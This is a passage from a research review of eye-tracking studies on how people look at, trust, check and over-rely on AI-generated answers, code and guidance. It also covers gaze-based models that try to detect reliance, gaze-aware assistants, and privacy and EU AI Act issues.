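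Every page in the experiment had a summary, so the experiment can't show how much attention the summaries took from the results. Allawati and colleagues compared their figures with earlier ones from Wu and colleagues, who tested pages with ordinary results only and pages with a single direct answer at the top:

| Share of fixation time | Results only | Direct answer and results | AI summary and results |
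|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or summary | – | 50% | 59% |
| First result | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Second result | 21% | 9% | 6% |

The first result received less than a third of the share it had on pages without an answer. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two studies used different people, pages and tasks. Below the summary, looking time and clicks both still tended to decrease down the list, much as in older studies.

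People paid more attention to the summary but did not generally find it more trustworthy. Of the 33 who answered a question about trust, 15 trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the summary more, and 6 gave mixed answers or saw no difference. When asked which was more useful, 15 chose the summary and 12 the results. Several people valued the summary because it was quick to read, which is a reason to look at it even if one doubts it.

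Eight people mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and some of them said they had used the ordinary results for this. The time people spent looking at the results may therefore include some verification, as well as some searching for things the summary had left out. People spent longer on the results when they rated them less relevant (r = −.33), which suggests that they were sometimes searching for information they could not find.

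The experiment could not record visits to the summaries' own sources because the researchers had removed the links to suit the eye-tracking equipment. Four participants said the missing sources were a reason for concern, so their distrust was partly caused by the experiment itself.

Data from ordinary browsing suggest that few people would have used the links anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. They also clicked less overall and ended their browsing sessions more often when an overview appeared, though Google may show overviews more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

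A 1% click rate doesn't mean that people deferred in the other 99% of visits. Someone might recognise the answer, compare it with the text under the ordinary links, or not care enough to check. Eye-tracking can detect the comparison, which doesn't show up in click records. To find out whether comparing protects people from errors, researchers would have to put known mistakes in some summaries and see who notices them.

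### Health answers with human and AI labels

On a search page, people know which text the AI wrote. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, separated the effect of knowing this from the effect of the text itself. They showed participants health questions, such as what a migraine is, with answers from either human professionals or a language model. The label above each answer named one of these sources but was wrong half the time, and participants did not know it could be wrong.

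The researchers first ran an online survey of 142 people, then recorded gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature from 40 people in a laboratory. Both groups rated their trust in each answer on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Average trust | Survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Written by human professionals | 3.89 | 3.62 |
| Written by a language model | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Labelled as human | 4.04 | 3.80 |
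| Labelled as AI | 3.82 | 3.67 |

People trusted the language model's text more, but they trusted any text less when it was labeled as coming from AI. All these differences were statistically significant, though none was larger than a quarter of a point.

Gaze differed with both the true source of a text and its label. Participants could not see the true source, so the differences between sources must come from the texts, for example from their length, vocabulary or structure, and don't show that participants detected an AI author. The same text can appear under either label, so a change in gaze with the label shows that participants' beliefs about the source affected how they read.

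Trust is still hard to infer from that change. One survey respondent said that an AI label made them trust a text less and read it more critically, which could lengthen their looking time. Another person who distrusts AI might give up on the text after a few lines, so two people who both report low trust could have different looking times.

The link between gaze and stated trust was moderate. A statistical model using both gaze and bodily signals correctly classified someone's trust in an answer as high or low in 73% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. People trusted the language model's answers more and also read them differently, so the statistical model may have predicted trust partly by detecting which kind of text someone was reading.

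The experiment measured trust but not reliance or verification. Participants did not have to act on the answers, and the screen showed only the question, the label, the answer and the rating scale. Someone who looked at an answer for a long time could compare it only with what they already knew.

### Guidance in a headset

In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Rejc (2026) had participants work through tasks using instructions in a PDF document. In some conditions, they also had a chat window with a language model, whose answers they could check against the PDF. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds digital panels to the wearer's view of the room. The equipment for the first study included an experimental juice mixer.

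In the first study, 18 people worked with highly accurate guidance from the language model and 18 worked without it. Trust was moderate and stable, while mental workload fell from task to task. People who reported a higher workload tended to report less trust, especially in the group with the AI. A person who finds a task hard may blame the assistant, or may have more trouble because the assistant's answers don't help. In either case, trust and workload could both affect how long they look at the chat window.

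In the second study, 18 people received guidance that contained errors. People who trusted the AI more followed wrong guidance more often, performed worse and showed less checking in their gaze. This agrees with the driving studies, in which people who trusted the car more looked at the road less. The second study also links trust, checking and errors, which are the three things researchers most want to connect.

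With only 18 people, however, the study could reliably detect only strong links. Checking may also have affected trust, rather than only the reverse, because someone who happens to notice an early error will probably trust the assistant less and check it more afterwards. Trust did fall after the early errors before it levelled off, and it was lower than in the first study.

With a headset, researchers must also decide what counts as evidence. A person can compare an instruction with the document, look at the machine in front of them, or try the instruction and watch what happens. If the researcher counts only looks at the document, someone who checks the machine instead will seem to have deferred to the AI.

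### Code suggestions

Programmers face a similar choice between reading the AI's code and trying it. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), an early eye-tracking study, compared programming with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the editor, to human pair programming. In pair programming, one person (the driver) types and the other (the navigator) reviews the code. The number of fixations on the code, the total looking time and the length of the first fixation all differed between Copilot and both human roles (p < .001). The paper concludes that programmers pay less visual attention to Copilot's code.

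Less looking may not mean less careful inspection. A driver has to look at the code to type it, and a navigator watches it appear a few characters at a time. Copilot's suggestion arrives complete, so a programmer can inspect it in less time. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could show people the same finished code and tell some that Copilot wrote it and others that a colleague did.

Knowing that an AI wrote the code may even make people check it more carefully. Elfares and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues in which developers who did not know that a language model was involved were more likely to overlook flaws in the logic. Elfares and colleagues call this automation bias, but that explanation fits less well, because people who don't know that an AI wrote the code can't be following it for that reason.

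Looking carefully at a suggestion also helps little if someone can't judge it. According to Elfares and colleagues, Prather and colleagues (2024) found that many novice programmers misunderstood AI-generated code or accepted it without question, which led to logic errors. Their gaze data suggested that students with little confidence in their ability were more susceptible to misleading suggestions.

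Differences in skill could make inspection time a misleading predictor of errors. Suppose an expert looks at each suggestion for 4 seconds and accepts 1 in 10 of the faulty ones, while a novice looks for 12 seconds and accepts 6 in 10. Between the two, longer inspection goes with more accepted errors, yet each might catch more faults by looking longer than usual. To test this, researchers would have to compare how long each programmer looked at the faulty suggestions they accepted with how long they looked at the ones they caught, using suggestions of similar length and difficulty.

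Elfares and colleagues cite research in which novices read code in an order closer to line by line, while experts made larger jumps between blocks. An expert whose gaze skips most of the suggestion may have gone straight to the most likely place for a mistake, such as the condition that ends a loop.

### When people check somewhere else

Some findings from fixed displays should also apply to text and code. A reader can look at a paragraph without taking it in, and a long look at the AI's answer can mean that the reader is either checking it or adopting it.

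The tendency to look harder at wrong advice may carry over less well to text and code. The intensive-care doctors could compare the AI's dose with their own, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer, so a fluent wrong one may not surprise them. If the answer leaves out an important exception, there is also nothing on the screen to draw their eyes to the omission, as with the chocolate moulds where the AI had missed a fault.

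We can also infer less from a missing look at the evidence, because the tenant can take the agreement out of the drawer, ring a friend or remember signing it. An eye tracker below the monitor would record any of these as a gap or as no look at the evidence. If the tenant looks away for 30 seconds, the recording can't show whether they were reading the agreement or making tea.

Programmers can verify code by running it, which requires very little looking. Suppose two programmers each get 100 suggestions from an AI, 10 of them faulty. Ana reads every suggestion closely and catches 6 of the faulty ones. Ben glances at each one, runs a set of tests and catches 8. Judged by time spent looking at the code, Ana seems careful and Ben seems to defer to the AI, but Ben lets through half as many faulty suggestions.

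Researchers can correct this impression by combining gaze data with a log of test runs, edits, deleted suggestions and opened pages. The log would show that Ben ran the tests, but not whether he knew what they covered. If he had asked the same assistant to write the tests, a passed test might be more advice that he had accepted without checking.

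## Can software infer reliance or trust from gaze as people work?

Once Ben has finished, a researcher can compare his gaze with the log of his test runs and judge how carefully he checked. Some researchers want software to make this judgement while people are still deciding, so that it could prompt someone who is about to accept an AI's answer unchecked. Eye trackers are fast enough for this, but inferring reliance or trust from gaze is difficult. In a 2026 experiment with 54 people, models that used only gaze were at best slightly better than chance at telling right decisions from wrong ones, despite an apparent accuracy of 79%.

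### How a model learns from gaze

The software first turns each decision into a list of features, such as the number of fixations on the evidence, the number of transitions between evidence and advice, and the average pupil diameter. The researcher then gives each decision a label, which the model learns to predict. A training program searches for the rule that best predicts the labels from the features. A very simple rule might predict deference whenever the dwell share of the evidence is below 0.10, if that cut-off produced the fewest errors in training. Most models combine many features, but what they learn still depends on the labels.

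Suppose an AI labels a hotel review "fake". The user compares the label with the review, decides that the review is genuine and rejects the advice, but the review really was fake. The user later rates their trust in the AI at 5 out of 7. This one decision could have any of four labels:

| Type of label | Label for this decision | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | High | What people report about their attitude to the AI |
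| Agreement | No | Whether the final answer will match the advice |
| Correctness | Wrong | Whether the final answer will be right |
| Verification | Yes | Whether the person compares the advice with the evidence |

A model trained on the first label would learn to associate this user's gaze with trust, while one trained on the second would associate the same gaze with rejecting advice. Correctness is an especially poor substitute for reliance, because being right means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

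Researchers test a model on decisions left out of its training data, but these may come from people whose other decisions were used to train it. Suppose Ana makes long fixations and gives high trust ratings, while Ben makes short fixations and gives low ones. If both contribute decisions to the training and test data, a model can do well just by distinguishing Ana from Ben, which doesn't help it predict a third person's trust. In a stricter test, researchers train the model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant. This is closer to real use, where software would often have new users.

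### Predicting agreement

Cao and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from the block puzzles, using agreement with the AI as the label. Their model predicted what share of the 16 squares in a person's final answer would match the AI's suggestion. They tested it on 90 puzzles by nine people whose data they had not used for training. With data from the first half of each puzzle, the mean squared error was 0.031. Its square root is about 0.18, so the predictions were typically off by almost three squares.

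Most of the information in this model came from sources other than gaze. The strongest predictor was how much the person's answer agreed with the AI's at the start (a standardised coefficient of 0.56). The number of times they looked over to the AI's suggestion had a coefficient of 0.20, and the coefficient for time spent looking at their own grid was almost zero. If someone's first squares match the AI's, their final answer is likely to match it too, whether or not they look at the suggestion. The model's error was also fairly low at the start of a puzzle, before there was any gaze to analyse.

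Cao and colleagues also predicted the dwell share of the advice, with a typical error of about 0.05, but mainly from another gaze measure, how often people had already looked over to the advice. The features they used had little influence on their predictions of how much people said they had relied on the AI.

The test may also overstate how well the models work. Cao and colleagues chose the features using data from all the trials, and if these included the trials of the nine test users, the test was not fully independent. Software also can't detect when someone is halfway through a decision without an estimate of how long the decision will take. In the block puzzles, it could estimate this from the number of coloured squares, but a medical diagnosis has no similar indicator of how long it will take, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

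### Predicting right and wrong decisions

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, examined whether gaze means the same thing with good advice, bad advice and no advice. Their 54 participants, mostly women under 25, each read 12 factual claims with some supporting evidence and judged whether each claim was true. Four claims came with no advice, four with correct advice from a language model and four with incorrect advice. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect advice for every claim, matched in length and format. After each claim, participants rated their confidence and mental workload.

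| Average | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental workload (1–7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

People made fewer fixations and saccades on the claim and evidence when the advice was correct than when they got no advice. They examined the claim and evidence more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct, and they took the longest to move on to the rating panel when it was incorrect. Each claim had a correct and an incorrect version of the advice, so harder claims are a less likely explanation for this difference than in the experiment with explanation cards for chest X-rays.

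However, the advice hardly affected people's accuracy. They were right about as often with correct advice as with none, and no less often with incorrect advice; the differences were not significant. Some people may have followed the advice while others reacted against it, but on average there was little sign of reliance, so there was little over-reliance for a model to detect. Both kinds of advice made people more confident, so a rise in confidence doesn't show that the advice changed their answers.

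Sun and colleagues then trained seven types of model on the gaze data and tested each on people who were not in its training data. With all three conditions combined, six of the seven predicted whether a decision was right with 78% or 79% accuracy. Participants were right about 79% of the time, so a program that ignored gaze and always predicted "right" would have done just as well. Sun and colleagues conclude that gaze carries robust information about whether a decision is right, but a model's accuracy means little until we compare it with the base rate, which is how common a label is in the data.

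Sun and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which does not have this problem. Most models give each decision a score and predict "right" if the score is above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, a model identifies more of the right decisions but also mistakes more of the wrong ones for right. The ROC curve plots these two rates against each other at every cut-off. As in the mammogram study, the area under the curve is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, which here means scoring a right decision above a wrong one. An area of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an area of 1 is perfect.

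Suppose a model gives three right decisions scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones scores of 0.7 and 0.4. Pairing each right decision with each wrong one makes six pairs. The right decision has the higher score in five, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that always predicts "right" gives every decision the same score. Ties count as half, so its area is 0.5 however often people are right.

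The seven models had areas between 0.49 and 0.62 for predicting whether decisions were right, so the signal was weak at best. The ranges were somewhat higher for mental workload (0.51 to 0.69) and confidence (0.59 to 0.67). By this measure, correctness was the hardest of the three to predict, although Sun and colleagues describe it as the easiest because the models' accuracy was highest for it. The best model for workload was 66% accurate, but one with an area of only 0.51 still reached 62%, probably by doing little more than guessing the more common label.

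This study comes closest to testing whether models can detect over-reliance in the decisions with incorrect advice, where a wrong answer meant agreeing with the advice. People were right in 82% of these decisions, so a model that always predicted a right answer would have been 82% accurate. The study's models were mostly 82% or 83% accurate, which Sun and colleagues present as an example of models doing better in a particular condition, but their areas under the curve were only 0.46 to 0.61. People agreed with the wrong advice in about 39 cases, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for even the best of the seven areas. Some of those 39 answers may also have been people's own mistakes, since people were wrong just as often without any advice.

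Sun and colleagues suggest that software should account for whether advice is present and whether it is correct. In one of their set-ups, the software sends each decision to a model trained only on data from the same condition. This can work in an experiment, where the researchers know which advice is wrong. In ordinary use, software that could detect wrong advice could correct it without needing to track the user's gaze.

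Adding information about each person, including age, experience with AI and general willingness to trust technology, raised the area for predicting mental workload from 0.62 to 0.76 in one model. But this information is the same for all of a person's decisions. It can help predict who tends to find the task demanding, but it can't show by itself which decisions that person found demanding, which a system that sends prompts would need to know.

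### Predicting trust

Trust is even harder to study as people work, because researchers have to interrupt them to ask about it. The study of health answers with human and AI labels asked participants about trust after each answer, but its model used bodily signals as well as gaze. *In the user's eyes we find trust* (Dechant, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl, 2023) proposes an experiment and contains no results, although its title suggests that gaze alone is enough.

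Dechant and colleagues planned a virtual reality study in which people would sort spoiled sweets from good ones beside a robotic arm with a simulated AI. The arm would make errors in 20% of rounds in one condition and 70% in the other, and people would rate their trust after each round. The researchers expected people with low trust to look at the arm more and to look back and forth between the arm and their own sweets more often.

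Under this prediction, a long look at the AI's work is a sign of distrust, whereas Cao and Huang had expected people to look longer at the AI's suggestion when they trusted it. Both could be right, since the tasks differ. A model trained on a robot-arm task could therefore misclassify reliance as distrust if someone used it with block puzzles.

The planned design also shares a problem with the driving study in which one group's car drove poorly. A model could predict trust fairly well just by detecting that people were watching errors. To show that the model had learned something about trust, the researchers would have to test it on people who saw the same errors but gave different trust ratings.

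### Detecting missing verification

Wu and colleagues tried to detect whether people properly verify an AI's messages, which is closer to what eye-tracking records. In their drone-monitoring task, an AI suggested alarms, and people had to balance deciding quickly against verifying the suggestions. They treat a suitable balance as appropriate reliance. They found that gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and that these patterns affected how well people did the task. In a second user study, they report, their model RelEYEance reliably detected over- and under-reliance during the task.

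This approach could flag someone who accepts a correct alarm without checking it. Because the alarm was right, the flag would be evidence of deference, not over-reliance.

Defining over-reliance by gaze can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a researcher labels a decision "over-reliance" whenever the person never looked at the evidence, and then trains a model on the same gaze data. The model could score 100% by learning that rule, without predicting anything else about the person.

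The researcher needs an outcome that does not depend on gaze. Suppose the AI raises 40 false alarms on purpose, and a model flags the user as over-reliant on 15 of them:

| | Planted false alarms | Accepted by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags over-reliance | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Model does not flag it | 25 | 5 (20%) |

In this invented example, the flag is useful because the user accepts false alarms four times as often when it is on. If both rates were 40%, the model would be detecting a gaze pattern unrelated to errors. Wu and colleagues found a link between gaze and performance, which suggests that RelEYEance measures something beyond its own definition of reliance. The reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues proposed could test this directly. The model would also have to flag over-reliance before the person answered, or a prompt would come too late.

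### Assistants that respond to gaze

Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, built an assistant that uses gaze to work out which parts of a text a reader found difficult. The reader wears glasses that film the scene ahead and track the eyes. Software marks the point of gaze on the video with a red dot, and every half-second a language model, GPT-4.1, records which word or object the dot is on. The model then searches these records for signs of difficulty, such as rereading. When the reader finishes, a voice assistant uses this analysis to discuss the passage with them.

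The study compared this assistant with one that guessed from the text alone which parts people would find hard. The 36 participants read a different passage with each assistant and answered three factual questions about each passage. They got 104 of 108 answers right (96.3%) with the gaze-aware assistant and 96 (88.9%) with the other (p = .019). The gains on questions about definitions and deeper understanding were smaller and not significant.

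Participants rated the gaze-based analysis of their reading as more accurate than the other analysis (5.50 versus 4.31 out of 7). When they later saw both side by side, 23 of the 36 preferred the gaze-based one, but this could be due to chance (p ≈ .13).

In interviews, participants described how the assistant misinterpreted their gaze. Some had reread a sentence to confirm something or to connect two ideas, which the assistant interpreted as confusion. One said they reread the parts they understood best. Another was comparing two terms, but the assistant inferred that they needed a definition of each. A system that monitors reliance could similarly misclassify verification as confusion.

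Timing was another problem. In an early pilot, the assistant frustrated people by interrupting their reading, even when it had correctly identified a difficulty. Danry and colleagues therefore had it wait until the end of the passage. Their system also took an average of 4.1 seconds to prepare help after recording a look, which would be too late for someone who accepts an AI's answer in three seconds. Newer language models may be faster, and a simple rule that checks whether the person has looked at the evidence could run almost instantly.

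The experiment tested help with reading, and participants didn't have to accept or reject advice that might be wrong, so it can't show whether gaze-aware help improves reliance. Gaze-aware help could even increase over-reliance, because people may trust an assistant that seems to identify exactly where they struggled, whether or not its answers are correct. One participant said about a gaze-based analysis, "because it was more specific than the last one, I trusted it".

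*Augmenting Monitoring Performance during Multi-UAV Supervisory Control with Adaptive Displays* presents an assistant for people who supervise several drones. It uses eye-tracking to estimate in real time which information needs their attention, and adapts the display to help them monitor it. Wu and colleagues suggest that RelEYEance could trigger messages to users, and Cao and colleagues planned a system that would adjust its support to each person's reliance.

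None of these projects has yet shown that gaze-triggered prompts help people reject wrong advice while still following right advice. A trial would need to compare a group without prompts, a group with prompts triggered by gaze, and a group that received the same number of prompts at random times. The third group is needed because any reminder to check might help. The AI's advice would also have to be wrong in some cases, so that researchers could measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Otherwise, prompts that made people reject all advice more often could look like a success.

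### False alarms

Even a good detector gives many false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 decisions if a system raised a false alarm on 20% of those that needed no prompt. The good detector catches 80% of the decisions that need a prompt, which corresponds to an ROC area of about 0.88. The weak detector has an ROC area of 0.62, like the best gaze models for correctness in Sun and colleagues' study. It would catch about 34% if its scores followed normal distributions with equal spread.

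| Detector | Decisions that need a prompt | Caught | False alarms | Share of prompts that are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 210 | 71 | 158 | 31% |
| Good | 210 | 168 | 158 | 52% |
| Weak | 50 | 17 | 190 | 8% |
| Good | 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |

In the last row, about five of every six prompts are unnecessary, even though the detector is much better than any in Sun and colleagues' study. People who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the prompts. An unnecessary prompt also takes time and may lead someone to abandon correct advice. A higher cut-off would give fewer false alarms, but the system would miss more decisions that need a prompt.

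A more modest system could prompt people only when they were about to accept important advice without having looked at the evidence at all, without trying to infer trust or over-reliance. When the evidence is new and necessary, not looking at it is more informative than looking. But people might learn to glance at the evidence to avoid the prompt, and a glance might do little to prevent mistakes, as with the engineering students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

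### Privacy and the law

Software that monitors gaze at work can record more than whether someone checked an answer. Danry and colleagues' system sends an image of the wearer's view to a language model every half-second. In a hospital, those images could include patients and their records. An employer could also use gaze records to judge staff, and might mistake an expert who needs only a brief look for someone careless.

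Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does not yet apply, but it will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The Act does not require eye-tracking for this, and organisations could also use training or clearer displays.

Other parts of the Act may restrict such monitoring. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include data about their behaviour. Since February 2025, it has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that only detects whether a nurse has looked at a chart does not obviously infer an emotion or an intention. Predicting that the nurse is about to accept the AI's advice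 comes closer to inferring an intention, which the definition covers but the ban does not mention. Trust is harder to classify because it is an attitude that may be partly emotional.
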